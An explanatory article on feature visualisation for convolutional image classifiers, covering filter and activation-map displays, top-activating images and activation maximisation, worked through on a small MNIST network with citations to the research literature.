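# Feature visualisation for convolutional neural networks, and the small networks and datasets on which it is tested

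## How a convolutional network works and what there is to visualise

Feature visualisation is a family of techniques for studying neural networks that recognise images. Such a network contains thousands or millions of small elements, each of which outputs a number when the network receives an image. A feature visualisation is a picture meant to show what one element responds to in general. The picture may show diagonal stripes for one element, and something like dog fur or the upper half of a handwritten 3 for another. A *unit* is any element whose response a researcher can measure, whether a single neuron or a whole channel, which is a grid of neurons that share the same weights.

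Such pictures are needed because developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models. A good score on test images does not show what a network has learned either, because two networks that give the same answers may compute them differently, and one may rely on a shortcut that fails on new data. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) gave an example that people still repeat in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog. They computed images that one of their networks would classify as dumbbells, and the dumbbells came out with a weightlifter's muscular arm attached. They suggested that the network might never have received a picture of a dumbbell without an arm holding it, a possibility that an accuracy figure would hardly have prompted anyone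 to consider. The post does not report any test of whether the network failed on dumbbells lying on the floor.

### From pixels to channels

A computer stores a grey image as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel. MNIST, the dataset used in most of the small experiments in this field, contains grey images of handwritten digits, each 28×28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The digits come from a larger collection written by US Census Bureau employees and high-school students. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) describes how MNIST's makers scaled each digit to fit a box of 20×20 pixels and then centred it in the frame. Pixel values run from 0 for blank background to 255 for full ink, and programs usually divide them by 255 to get values between 0 and 1.

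A convolutional network processes this grid with filters, which are small grids of weights, say 5×5. To apply a filter, the program lays it over the top-left corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the 25 products and adds a constant called the bias. It then moves the filter one pixel along and repeats the calculation, until it has covered every position. The results form a new grid, called a *channel* or *feature map*, and each number in it is the response of one neuron. All the neurons in a channel therefore use the same weights and bias, each on its own patch of the image.

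A made-up 5×5 filter shows how a weighted sum can detect a feature. Its weights are −1 in the top two rows, 0 in the middle row and +1 in the bottom two rows, and its bias is 0. If a patch of the image is blank except for solid ink in the bottom two rows, the sum is 10. If the same patch is upside down, the sum is −10. If the patch is entirely blank or entirely inked, the sum is 0. The filter therefore responds to the upper edge of a horizontal stroke, wherever that edge lies in the image. In a real network, the weights are set by training.

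A ReLU (rectified linear unit) usually follows the filter, replacing every negative number with zero and leaving the positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers could compute only a weighted sum of the pixels, however many layers it had. Pooling then shrinks the grid. Max pooling, the common form, divides a channel into 2×2 blocks and keeps only the largest number in each. This discards the exact position of a response, and Dumoulin and Visin (2016) note in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* that it makes the output insensitive to small shifts of the input.

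A second layer of filters repeats the process on the first layer's output. This input has several channels, so each filter has a separate 5×5 grid of weights for each channel and sums the results across channels to produce a single new channel. The filter's weights refer to combinations of first-layer responses rather than pixels, which is the main reason we need a special technique to picture what a deeper unit responds to.

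### The example network

The *example network* includes all of this and is small enough to count by hand. It classifies MNIST digits using two convolutional layers and is a smaller variant of LeNet-5. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described LeNet-5, which banks used to read millions of cheques a month.

| Step | Output | Parameters | Patch of the image that can affect one output value |
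|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 28×28 | none | 1×1 |
| 8 filters of 5×5, then ReLU | 24×24×8 | 208 | 5×5 |
| 2×2 max pooling | 12×12×8 | none | 6×6 |
| 16 filters of 5×5, then ReLU | 8×8×16 | 3,216 | 14×14 |
| 2×2 max pooling | 4×4×16 | none | 16×16 |
| 10 weighted sums | 10 logits | 2,570 | 28×28 |

Dumoulin and Visin derive the rule for these sizes by counting the positions a filter can take. A filter of width *k* fits into an input of width *i* at *i* − *k* + 1 positions, so a 5×5 filter reduces a width of 28 to 24 and, later, 12 to 8. Pooling moves in steps of two, so it halves the width each time.

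The network has 5,994 parameters. Each of the 8 filters in the first layer has 25 weights and a bias, which makes 8 × 26 = 208. Each of the 16 filters in the second layer has 25 weights for each of the 8 channels, plus a bias, which makes 16 × 201 = 3,216. The last pooling step leaves 4 × 4 × 16 = 256 numbers, and each of the ten outputs takes a weighted sum of them and adds a bias, which makes 10 × 257 = 2,570. The total is small mostly because each filter uses the same weights at every position. If each of the 4,608 neurons in the first layer had its own weight for each of the 784 pixels, that layer alone would need more than 3.6 million parameters instead of 208.

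The last column of the table gives the *receptive field*, the patch of the input image that can affect a given neuron. For a network with a single path from input to output, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width as

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l} (k_l - 1)\prod_{m<l} s_m ,$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling window at step $l$, and $s_m$ is the stride, the distance that the window moves at each earlier step. For a neuron in the second convolutional layer the sum has three terms: 4 from the first filter, 1 from the pooling window, and 4 × 2 = 8 from the second filter, whose neighbouring inputs lie two pixels apart because of the pooling. Adding 1 gives 14.

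Each neuron in the second layer depends on a 14×14 patch of the image. This is about half the area of the 20×20 box that the digits fill, so no such neuron can depend on a complete digit. A picture computed for a single one may contain a corner, a small loop or the crossing of two strokes. If it seems to contain a full-size 8, something has gone wrong in the method. A picture computed for a whole channel may fill the entire frame, because it may excite all 64 of the channel's neurons at once.

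### Scores, probabilities and training

The ten final numbers are the *logits*, one raw score for each digit, and the highest decides the label. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} ,$$

where $z_k$ is the logit for digit $k$. All ten results are positive and they add up to 1. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, treat a logit as the evidence that the network has found for one class, and a probability as how likely that class is once the evidence for all the classes has been weighed.

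An image made to raise the probability of one class may mainly show the absence of other classes, because the softmax probability depends on every logit. Suppose the logit for the digit 3 is 4, the logit for 8 is 2 and the other eight are 0. The softmax then gives 3 a probability of 78%. Lowering only the logit for 8, to −2, raises that probability to 87%, although the image contains no more evidence for a 3 than before.

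Where do the 5,994 numbers come from? They start out random, and training adjusts them. A loss function measures how wrong the output is for a labelled image; the usual choice for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct digit, which is about 0.25 for a probability of 78% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%. The program works out the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter and moves each a little way downhill:

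$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for a small step size. This is gradient descent. Back-propagation makes it affordable, because it computes all the slopes by working backwards from the output to the input. In practice the program updates the parameters after one image or a small batch instead of the whole training set. The path down is then noisier, but LeCun and colleagues observe that on large sets with many similar examples it usually arrives considerably faster.

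They also remark that performance on the training set is of little interest in practice, which is why MNIST keeps its 10,000 test images separate. Yadav and Bottou trained a variant of LeNet-5 that misclassified 0.82% of those images. The example network is smaller, so this figure indicates what this kind of design can achieve rather than how well the example network performs.

Visualisation starts after training, with the parameters fixed. Back-propagation can also compute the gradient of any unit's response with respect to the pixels. The usual way to compute a feature visualisation is gradient ascent on the image, which adjusts the pixels along that gradient to increase the unit's response.

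### Three questions about a trained network

*Feature Visualization* lists what one might visualise: a single neuron, a channel, an entire layer, a logit or a class probability. The example network has 5,632 neurons in its two convolutional layers but only 24 channels and 10 logits, so a person could look at a picture for every channel and logit in a few minutes. Large networks have millions of neurons. For this reason, Molnar recommends visualising channels in the textbook chapter *Learned Features*, though Inception V1, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, still has more than 5,000 channels. The pictures from that network progress roughly from edges and simple textures in the early layers to more complex patterns in later layers and objects or parts of objects near the end.

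A picture of a unit shows what the unit responds to in general, not in any one photograph or digit. *Attribution* methods address why the network gave a particular image its label. For a handwritten 7 that the example network labels correctly, an attribution map, also called a saliency map, marks the pixels that affected the score. A simple version uses the slope of the logit for 7 with respect to each pixel, so a bright horizontal bar in the map would mean that small changes to the bar alter the score most. The map could look quite different for another person's 7. Barez and colleagues stress that such maps show which parts of the input matter for a prediction, but not how the network represents those parts or uses them from layer to layer.

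Feature visualisation and attribution are easy to confuse, partly because some authors have used "feature visualization" as a name for attribution, as Olah and colleagues mention. *Learned Features* notes that the two also work well together, because attribution can pick out the channels that mattered for one image and feature visualisation gives an idea of what those channels respond to.

*Inversion* addresses a third question, which is how much information about an image a layer keeps. For the same handwritten 7, a researcher would record the 256 numbers after the second pooling step, put the image aside, and search for an image that produces the same 256 numbers. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, write the search as

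$$x^{*} = \arg\min_x \; \lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi(x_0) \rVert^2 + \lambda R(x) ,$$

where $x_0$ is the original image, $\Phi$ gives the layer's activations, and $R$ is a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, on images that look unnatural. In a later paper, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2015), they show how close this is to feature visualisation. Replace the distance with the negative of one unit's response, and the same procedure searches for an image that excites that unit, with no original image to match.

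Counting each layer's outputs gives part of the answer for the example network. The first convolutional layer outputs 4,608 numbers for 784 pixels, so it could keep all the information in the image. The 256 numbers after the second pooling step are too few to distinguish all images, and the ten logits distinguish even fewer. Many different images must therefore produce the same numbers, and by that point the network has discarded whatever differs among them. Mahendran and Vedaldi studied this experimentally on a much larger network trained on ImageNet. Several of its layers kept photographically accurate information about the image. From the 1,000 logits alone, they obtained several visibly different reconstructions that the network treated as practically equivalent.

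Such reconstructions look natural partly because the penalty $R$ fills in low-level detail that the layer may have lost. Later layers also may not use all the information that a layer contains. The example network might preserve the exact thickness of a pen stroke through both convolutions but give it no weight in any of the ten scores.

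## Looking at filters, activation maps and top-activating images

Some visualisations need no gradient ascent. A researcher can draw a filter's weights as a small image, display its responses to one digit or photograph, or search a dataset for the images that activate a unit most strongly.

### Filters drawn as images

A first-layer filter in the example network has one weight for each of the 25 pixels it covers, so a program can draw it as a 5×5 grey image, with light squares for positive weights and dark squares for negative ones. The upper-edge filter described earlier would appear as a dark band above a light one. Apart from the bias, this picture is a complete description of what the filter computes, because the response before ReLU is linear in the pixels:

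$$a = w \cdot x + b ,$$

where $x$ is the patch of the image, $w$ the filter's weights and $b$ its bias. The picture also shows the filter's preferred input. As Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, point out, among all inputs of a fixed size (measured by the sum of squared pixel values) the one with the highest response is proportional to the filter itself. MNIST pixels cannot be negative, so the best patch in practice has full ink under the positive weights and none under the negative ones.

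In *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007) trained 200 units on MNIST without labels, using a penalty that kept each unit inactive for most images. Each unit had weights for the whole digit, and many of these weights, displayed as images, roughly resembled pen strokes. The same method applied to 14×14 patches of photographs produced edges at various angles. The lecture handout *Looking at parameters*, by François Fleuret, shows the 32 first-layer filters of a LeNet trained on MNIST. Each is 5×5, and they look like edges in different orientations. Filter size probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of MNIST filters, since a 5×5 window often contains only one side of a stroke.

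Plotting a network's filters can reveal faults. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) plotted the first layer of AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They saw very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between, and some "dead" filters with no visible pattern. They reduced the filters from 11×11 to 7×7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2. The new filters were more distinctive, fewer were dead, and the network classified images more accurately. But an unpromising first layer does not always mean a bad network. Erhan and colleagues trained a network on photographs, and its first-layer filters lacked the usual clean edges, yet edge-like patterns appeared when they visualised its second layer by other means. They said they might have dismissed the model if they had looked only at the filters.

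In the example network, the method already fails at the second layer. A program can still draw a filter's 200 weights there as eight small grey images, one for each input channel. But a light square, which meant "ink here" in the first layer, now means that a response from, say, channel 3 at this position raises the filter's output. To interpret it, a person must already know what channel 3 detects, and must then combine eight such images mentally. Fleuret shows the second layer of the MNIST LeNet this way, with 32 small images per filter, and finds it harder to interpret because of the number of channels and because the inputs have passed through a nonlinearity.

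*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) offers some partial remedies. One is to compress the input channels into three and draw them as red, green and blue. This shows whether a filter has learned any spatial structure, but not what the structure is for. Another is to pick the input channels with the largest weights and place a feature visualisation of each beside its grid as a label. This requires trustworthy visualisations of the lower channels, and it leaves out many small weights whose importance is unknown. Many units also respond to several unrelated things (they are *polysemantic*), so a single label may not fit. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) describes the same obstacle to reading the weights of language models directly. Bilinear networks, which have no ReLU, are an exception because their weights can be decomposed exactly.

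### Activation maps

An activation map shows a channel's responses to one image, rather than its weights, as a grid with brighter squares for stronger responses. For a handwritten 7, the example network produces eight 24×24 maps after the first layer and sixteen 8×8 maps after the second. If one of the first-layer filters were the upper-edge filter, its map would show a bright line along the top of the 7's horizontal bar and be nearly black elsewhere. In *Looking at activations*, Fleuret follows one MNIST digit through LeNet. Edges are clear in the first maps, pooling makes the maps coarser, and those after the second convolution are hard to interpret.

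Activation maps are more informative when the viewer can change the image. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) presents a program that displays them live from a webcam, including all 256 of the 13×13 maps in the fifth convolutional layer of a network similar to AlexNet. One channel responded wherever a face appeared, including the faces of cats and lions, and kept responding as people moved or changed the lighting. ImageNet has no class for faces, so the network apparently learned to detect them because they help to identify other things.

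Yosinski and colleagues also found channels that respond to text, flowers and fruit, and were surprised that single channels could be so specific. Fleuret warns that individual channels usually have no clear meaning, because the network spreads information across many of them. A few striking examples are compatible with this, since they show only that some channels have a clear meaning.

Activation maps also reveal dead filters. If a filter's weights and bias make its sum negative for every patch in the dataset, ReLU turns every response into zero and the map is always black. ReLU's slope is also zero for negative inputs, so gradient descent no longer changes the filter's weights and the filter usually stays dead. A common cause is too large a step size in training. One dead first-layer channel in the example network would waste its own 26 parameters and the 400 second-layer weights attached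 to it, about 7% of the total. A working filter can also give a black map for a single image if nothing in that image activates it, so the check needs many varied images.

### Top-activating images

To find out what a unit responds to across a whole dataset, a program can run every image through the network, record the unit's responses and sort them. For one second-layer channel of the example network, the MNIST training set gives 60,000 × 64 = 3.84 million responses. Each response comes from a known 14×14 patch, so the program can cut out the patches with the highest responses and show them side by side. Zeiler and Fergus show the top nine for each channel. Because the patches are real data, the viewer doesn't have to interpret strange computed images.

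Erhan and colleagues point out that it is hard to decide how many top-activating images to keep and to work out what they have in common. Nine can be too few to show everything a channel responds to. One channel studied by Yosinski and colleagues responded most strongly to dog faces and had no flowers in its top nine images, yet it also responded to the flowers on a patterned blanket. Keeping more images helps only if some with flowers rank high enough to be included, and a person comparing hundreds of patches may still miss them.

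A more serious problem is that a patch contains many things besides whatever excited the unit, so it is hard to tell cause from correlation. Zeiler and Fergus examined one set of nine patches whose objects had little in common. They traced the responses back to the pixels and found that the channel responded to the grass in the background. Objects that do match can be just as misleading. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied a unit in Inception V1 whose top-activating images included many clocks. The unit responds to curves, including the round rims of clocks, but a viewer could reasonably have called it a clock detector.

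Researchers can settle such cases by changing the image. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded how a channel's response changed. The response fell sharply when the square covered the structure they believed had caused it. Cammarata and colleagues drew simple artificial curves without a clock, and some of these drawings raised the curve unit's response to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. The same approach would work on MNIST. If a channel's top patches all come from 9s, a researcher could erase the loop or the stem and see which change lowers the response.

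*Feature Visualization* notes that searching a dataset can show the whole range of a unit's responses, whereas optimisation generally gives one extreme example. Cammarata and colleagues used the whole range to test whether their unit was a curve detector. It fired in only 11% of cases. Images with strong responses contained curves at the expected angle, those with weak positive responses contained flatter or tilted curves, and the most negative responses came from curves facing other ways. Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's responses, and his labels matched the response levels well.

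Clear and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the unit's average output. The paper attributes the rest to noise and to faint curves that Cammarata had overlooked, and further visualisations did reveal subtle curves in many of the images. This explanation is plausible, but the labels came from one person who already knew the hypothesis, and the correction relied on visualisations of the same network. The evidence that strong responses indicate curves is much better than the evidence that the unit responds only to curves.

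Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, uses a simple version of this check, dividing the range from zero to the highest observed response into ten equal intervals and sampling images at random from each. A random sample of all images would mostly contain ones that barely excite the unit, while a list of the top images would leave out those that produce weaker responses. Sampling from equal intervals avoids both problems but does not show how rare the strong responses are. Researchers have also tested how well top-activating images help volunteers predict a unit's behaviour.

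### Drawing a higher unit from lower filters

Lee and colleagues visualised second-layer units using only the weights. They multiplied the picture of each first-layer filter by the weight connecting it to the second-layer unit, then added the pictures together. In their network most of these weights were close to zero, so a few filters dominated each sum. Many of the resulting pictures looked like long contours, corners or junctions of edges.

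They also tested their units with drawings of two lines meeting at different angles. They plotted the full responses of four units, which they describe as fairly typical, and each responded most when the lines matched its strongest first-layer edges. This is better evidence than the appearance of the pictures because the drawings passed through the whole network, including its nonlinearity. However, they had first excluded units that did not respond strongly to corners and edges.

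In a convolutional network, the sum must also take account of position. Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009), in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*, used weighted sums to draw the second layer of such a network. Drawing a second-layer filter in the example network this way means adding up 200 weighted copies of the first-layer filters, each shifted to its proper place. With max pooling, the weights do not determine which of the four positions in a 2×2 block supplied the largest response. One can spread each copy evenly over the four positions, which gives a slightly blurred picture of 14×14 pixels.

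The method treats the network as though the nonlinearity between the layers did not exist. Suppose that a second-layer unit computes

$$h(x) = \sum_j v_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j) ,$$

where $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the weights and bias of first-layer filter $j$, $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function and $v_j$ is the weight from that filter to the unit. The weighted-sum picture and the gradient of the unit's response are

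$$\text{picture} = \sum_j v_j w_j , \qquad \frac{\partial h}{\partial x} = \sum_j v_j\,\sigma'(w_j \cdot x + b_j)\,w_j .$$

The two expressions differ only in the slope $\sigma'$, which depends on the image. Erhan and colleagues derive this for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that flattens at both ends. If no first-layer unit is near a flat end, the slopes are similar and the two expressions point in roughly the same direction. With ReLU, the slope is 1 for an active filter and 0 for an inactive one, so the picture equals the gradient exactly when every filter with a nonzero weight is active.

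For example, suppose the 5×5 upper-edge filter is applied to the same patch as a left-edge filter of the same size, which has weights of −1 in the left two columns, 0 in the middle column and +1 in the right two. A second-layer unit adds their responses after ReLU, with a weight of 1 each, and there are no biases. The weighted-sum picture has values of 2 in the lower-right corner and −2 in the upper-left corner, so it looks like a detector for the upper-left corner of an inked area. The table gives the results for three patches, each blank except for a solid 3×3 block of ink.

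| Position of the ink | Upper-edge filter | Left-edge filter | Unit's response | Response implied by the picture | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower right | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 | Both filters added |
| Lower left | 6 | −6 | 6 | 0 | Upper-edge filter only |
| Upper left | −6 | −6 | 0 | −12 | Zero |

The picture is exactly right for the first patch, which excites the unit as much as any patch can. It implies no response to the second patch, but the unit responds at half its maximum because ReLU has removed the negative number that would have cancelled the positive one.

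The picture can even be uniformly grey. If the unit combines the upper-edge filter with the same filter turned upside down, the weights cancel everywhere. The unit still responds with 10 to solid ink in either the top two rows or the bottom two. Voss and colleagues found a real case in Inception V1 with "expanded weights", a later form of the method that multiplies the weights of successive layers together. Some units there detect a boundary between fine and smooth texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. In their expanded weights, fine texture appears to have no effect, but it actually excites or inhibits these units depending on where it lies.

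Erhan and colleagues add that keeping only the strongest filters can mislead and that there is no clear rule for how many to keep. They chose 100 by eye. On MNIST, they judged that weighted sums recovered only parts of the patterns that activation maximisation found. For units whose weights cancel, Voss and colleagues suggest computing the gradient at a particular image, which accounts for the filters active there.

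## Activation maximisation, or computing an image that excites a unit

*Activation maximisation* uses gradient ascent through the complete trained network to compute a new image that excites a unit. It is not limited to images that someone has already collected, as a dataset search is, and it accounts for the nonlinearities between layers, which a weighted sum of filters ignores. Erhan and colleagues introduced the method in 2009, reasoning that a search for the strongest response need not stay within the training or test set.

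### The objective and the algorithm

They stated the problem as

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{\lVert x\rVert=\rho} h(x) ,$$

where $h(x)$ is the unit's activation for the image $x$, with the network's parameters held fixed. The norm $\lVert x\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values, and $\rho$ is a number chosen in advance. By "activation" they meant the unit's weighted sum plus its bias, before any nonlinear function. Without a limit on the norm the problem may have no answer. Doubling every pixel value doubles the response of a linear unit with no bias, and nothing stops the program from doubling the values again.

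Gradient ascent then works as follows:

1. Fill an image with random values. For MNIST, Erhan and colleagues drew 784 numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Run the image through the network and record the unit's activation.
3. Back-propagate from the unit to the pixels, which gives the slope of the activation with respect to each pixel.
4. Take a small step uphill, $x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\partial h/\partial x$.
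5. Rescale the image so that its norm is $\rho$ again. They set $\rho$ to the average norm of the images in the dataset.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the activation hardly increases.

This loop does not keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Erhan and colleagues tried enforcing that range on MNIST and got worse results, so they allowed negative values and displayed the images as they would filters, with grey for zero.

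A unit with two inputs, weights of (3, 4) and no bias can be solved by hand. If the input must have a norm of 1, the activation $3x_1 + 4x_2$ is largest when the input points in the same direction as the weights. The weights have a norm of 5, so dividing them by 5 gives $x$ = (0.6, 0.8), with an activation of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Gradient ascent approaches the same answer if the input is rescaled to a norm of 1 after each step. Starting at (1, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the first step leads to (1.3, 0.4), which is rescaled to (0.96, 0.29). The activation rises from 3 to 4.04, then to 4.56 and 4.80, and approaches 5. The method fails only if it starts at the exact opposite of the answer, because each step then shortens the input without changing its direction, and rescaling restores it.

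For a deeper unit, the gradient depends on the image, so the program must recompute it at every step. The search may also stop at a local maximum, where every small change to the image lowers the activation, even though a very different image would excite the unit more.

### When ReLU blocks the gradient

Suppose a ReLU follows the two-input unit and the search starts at (−1, 0). The weighted sum is −3, so the output is 0. A nearby input such as (−0.9, 0.1) gives a sum of −2.3, and the output is still 0. The slope is zero in every direction, so step 4 leaves the image unchanged.

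Maximising the sum before the ReLU, as in Erhan and colleagues' definition, solves the problem for the chosen unit but not for the layers beneath it. In the example network, a second-layer neuron's gradient reaches the image only through active first-layer neurons. If all eight first-layer biases were negative, a blank image would activate none of those neurons and the search could not begin. Lucid, the software library published with *Feature Visualization*, has a workaround, which *Source code for visual.redirect_relu* reimplements. During the first 16 steps, whenever a layer's ReLUs would block the whole gradient for an image, the program lets through the part that would push inactive neurons towards firing.

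A partial blockage is harder to notice, because the search still produces a picture. In *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024) constructed toy functions that are maximised by an all-white image. Pixel values run from −1 (black) to 1 (white). One function applies ReLU to every pixel and adds the results. Gradient ascent whitens the pixels that start above zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

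Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero, cures this case but fails in others. With a slope of 0.1, consider

$$f(x) = \mathrm{LReLU}(x) + \mathrm{LReLU}(-0.2x)$$

for a single pixel. White gives 0.98 and black gives 0.1. But on the dark side of zero the function rises towards black, so a pixel that starts dark ends up black. The final image is then largely a record of the random starting image.

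Linse and colleagues propose keeping ReLU when computing the activation and using the leaky slope only when computing the gradient. They tried this on the class scores of ResNet-18, a network trained on ImageNet. After 500 steps without regularisation, the average score was about 330, compared with 300 for the ordinary gradient. The images also looked cleaner to them. But when the slope was too large, something like animal faces appeared in the image for the class "poncho". They suspect that a part of the network devoted to faces dominated the search. Changing the gradient can therefore change the content of the image, and a viewer who did not know this might conclude that the network associates ponchos with animals.

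### The experiments of 2009

Erhan and colleagues tested their method on two kinds of network that learn without labels. In a deep belief net, each layer learns a probability model of the outputs of the layer below. In a stack of denoising autoencoders, each layer learns to reconstruct its input from a randomly corrupted copy. Neither network was convolutional, so a unit could respond to the whole image. The researchers trained the networks on 2.5 million digits, made by randomly stretching and bending MNIST images, and separately on 100,000 patches of photographs, each 12×12 pixels.

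For each unit in the second and third layers, they ran the search from nine random starting images and kept the result with the highest activation. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. This surprised them, since a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the pixels and could easily have many local maxima. They concluded that either they had been consistently lucky or, for these networks and datasets, each unit's response had close to a single peak.

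Many of the third-layer pictures for MNIST were complex, and some looked like "pseudo-digits". A picture that excited the whole layer would reveal little about any one unit, so the researchers fed every computed picture back into the network and recorded the responses of all the units. Each picture generally excited its own unit much more than the others, after an adjustment for units that respond to nearly everything.

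The deep belief net also allowed a comparison with sampling. Because it models the probability of images, a program can hold one unit "on" and generate images that are likely under that condition. The samples looked like digits, of one or two types per unit, and their average looked like a digit or two superimposed digits. Activation maximisation gave sharper patterns that looked more like parts of digits. Bayes' rule helps to explain the difference:

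$$p(h{=}1 \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid h{=}1)\,p(h{=}1)}{p(x)} .$$

Sampling favours images that are common when the unit is on, which makes the numerator large. Activation maximisation looks for a high value of the left-hand side, so it also favours images that are rare otherwise. A whole digit contains many strokes that are equally common when the unit is off, and these don't affect the ratio. Erhan and colleagues thought the partial patterns might describe the unit itself more accurately, since a sampled digit also reflects the activity of all the other units. They had no objective way to choose between the methods and judged the pictures by eye.

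When the photographic patches were made modestly larger, at 20×20 pixels, different starting points no longer converged to one pattern. The researchers suggested that MNIST and the smaller patches might be simple enough for the method to work, but that larger images might not be. They still hoped that convolutional networks would produce good visualisations for large images.

### Class images from a convolutional network

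Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Since the network had learned from labels, each of its 1,000 output neurons stood for a known class, such as "ostrich", and a viewer could compare the picture with the name. They searched for

$$\arg\max_{I}\; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I\rVert^2 ,$$

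where $S_c(I)$ is the logit for class $c$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty does the same job as Erhan and colleagues' fixed norm. For the two-input unit, the best input is the weight vector divided by $2\lambda$, so setting $\lambda$ to 2.5 gives (0.6, 0.8) again. In a deep network the two versions can differ, because the penalty lets each class settle on its own norm.

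The search started from an image of zeros, which represented the average of the training photographs because that average had been subtracted from every input. The average was added back at the end. The resulting images contained recognisable features of their classes, often repeated across the frame, and several aspects of a class could appear in one image. This is consistent with the objective, which rewards evidence for an ostrich anywhere in the image and has no term for the number of ostriches.

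### Choosing what to maximise

The same loop works for any quantity that has a gradient with respect to the pixels. The table lists the usual choices, where $a_{ijc}$ is the activation at position $(i, j)$ in channel $c$.

| Target | Quantity to maximise | In the example network |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | $a_{ijc}$ | One of the 1,024 values in the second convolutional layer |
| Channel | $\sum_{i,j} a_{ijc}$ | The 64 values of one second-layer channel, added together |
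| Layer | $\sum_{i,j,c} a_{ijc}^2$ | The squares of all 1,024 values, added together |
| Direction | $\sum_c v_c \sum_{i,j} a_{ijc}$ | A weighted sum of the 16 channels |
| Logit | $z_k$ | The raw score for one digit |
| Probability | $p_k$ | The softmax output for one digit |

Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* are of channels, and they usually contain many copies of one pattern. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, by Cadena, Weis and colleagues, points out that a channel's total response does not depend on where a pattern lies, because the same filter operates everywhere. Only a picture of a single neuron can show whether that neuron keeps responding when a pattern shifts within its own patch. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) extends the channel objective to a vision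 transformer, a network that represents an image as a sequence of patches. The extended objective takes one number from the description of each patch and combines these numbers across all patches.

The DeepDream objective squares the activations of a whole layer. This makes the gradient strongest for neurons that are already active, so the search exaggerates whatever the layer responds to in the current image. The resulting image reflects the layer as a whole and shows little about any particular unit.

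Researchers disagree about class probabilities. Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising them and found the results less visually striking than those from logits. They blamed the softmax, which rewards lower scores for the other classes. Zhu and Cangelosi gave the same reason for choosing logits in 2025. There is another possible explanation in the gradients, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, compare:

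$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial x} = p_k\Big(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x}\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x} .$$

With 1,000 classes, a random image might give the chosen class a probability of 0.001. The gradient of the probability is a thousand times smaller than the gradient of its logarithm, so a search with an ordinary step size barely changes the image. Both gradients subtract the gradients of competing classes, so if maximising the logarithm works well, competition between classes was not the main problem with maximising the probability.

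Reports on the logarithm are mixed. Nguyen and colleagues say in their survey that it worked well in earlier experiments, which used a learned image generator to keep the pictures realistic. *Feature Visualization* reports that an equivalent reformulation of the softmax worked no better than the raw probability, but that strong generative models fix the problem. Perhaps both explanations are partly right, and keeping the image realistic leaves the search fewer ways to suppress other classes without drawing the desired one.

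Competition between classes can also be useful. An image that maximises the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the output for "impala" too, perhaps even more strongly, because the two antelopes look alike. To find out how a network distinguishes them, the survey suggests raising one activation while lowering the other. In the example network, maximising the logit for 8 minus the logit for 3 should similarly emphasise the strokes that close the loops of an 8.

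That difference is a direction, in which one weight is 1 and another is −1. Directions matter because a network may represent a feature by a combination of units. *Feature Visualization* adds a unit that responds to black-and-white images to one that responds to mosaics, and obtains a black-and-white mosaic. The paper also visualises random directions. Many seem interpretable, though less often than individual units do, and the paper's examples were hand-picked for interpretability. Single units are therefore a reasonable place to start, but they are not the only meaningful components of a layer.

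### Units with several preferred images

A single image is a poor description of a polysemantic unit. *Feature Visualization* found one such unit in a later layer of Inception V1 that responds to the faces of cats and foxes and to the bodies of cars. A unit that detects only one kind of object can also have several preferred images, because the object can vary in appearance. An output for "bell pepper", for example, should respond to red and green peppers, whole or sliced.

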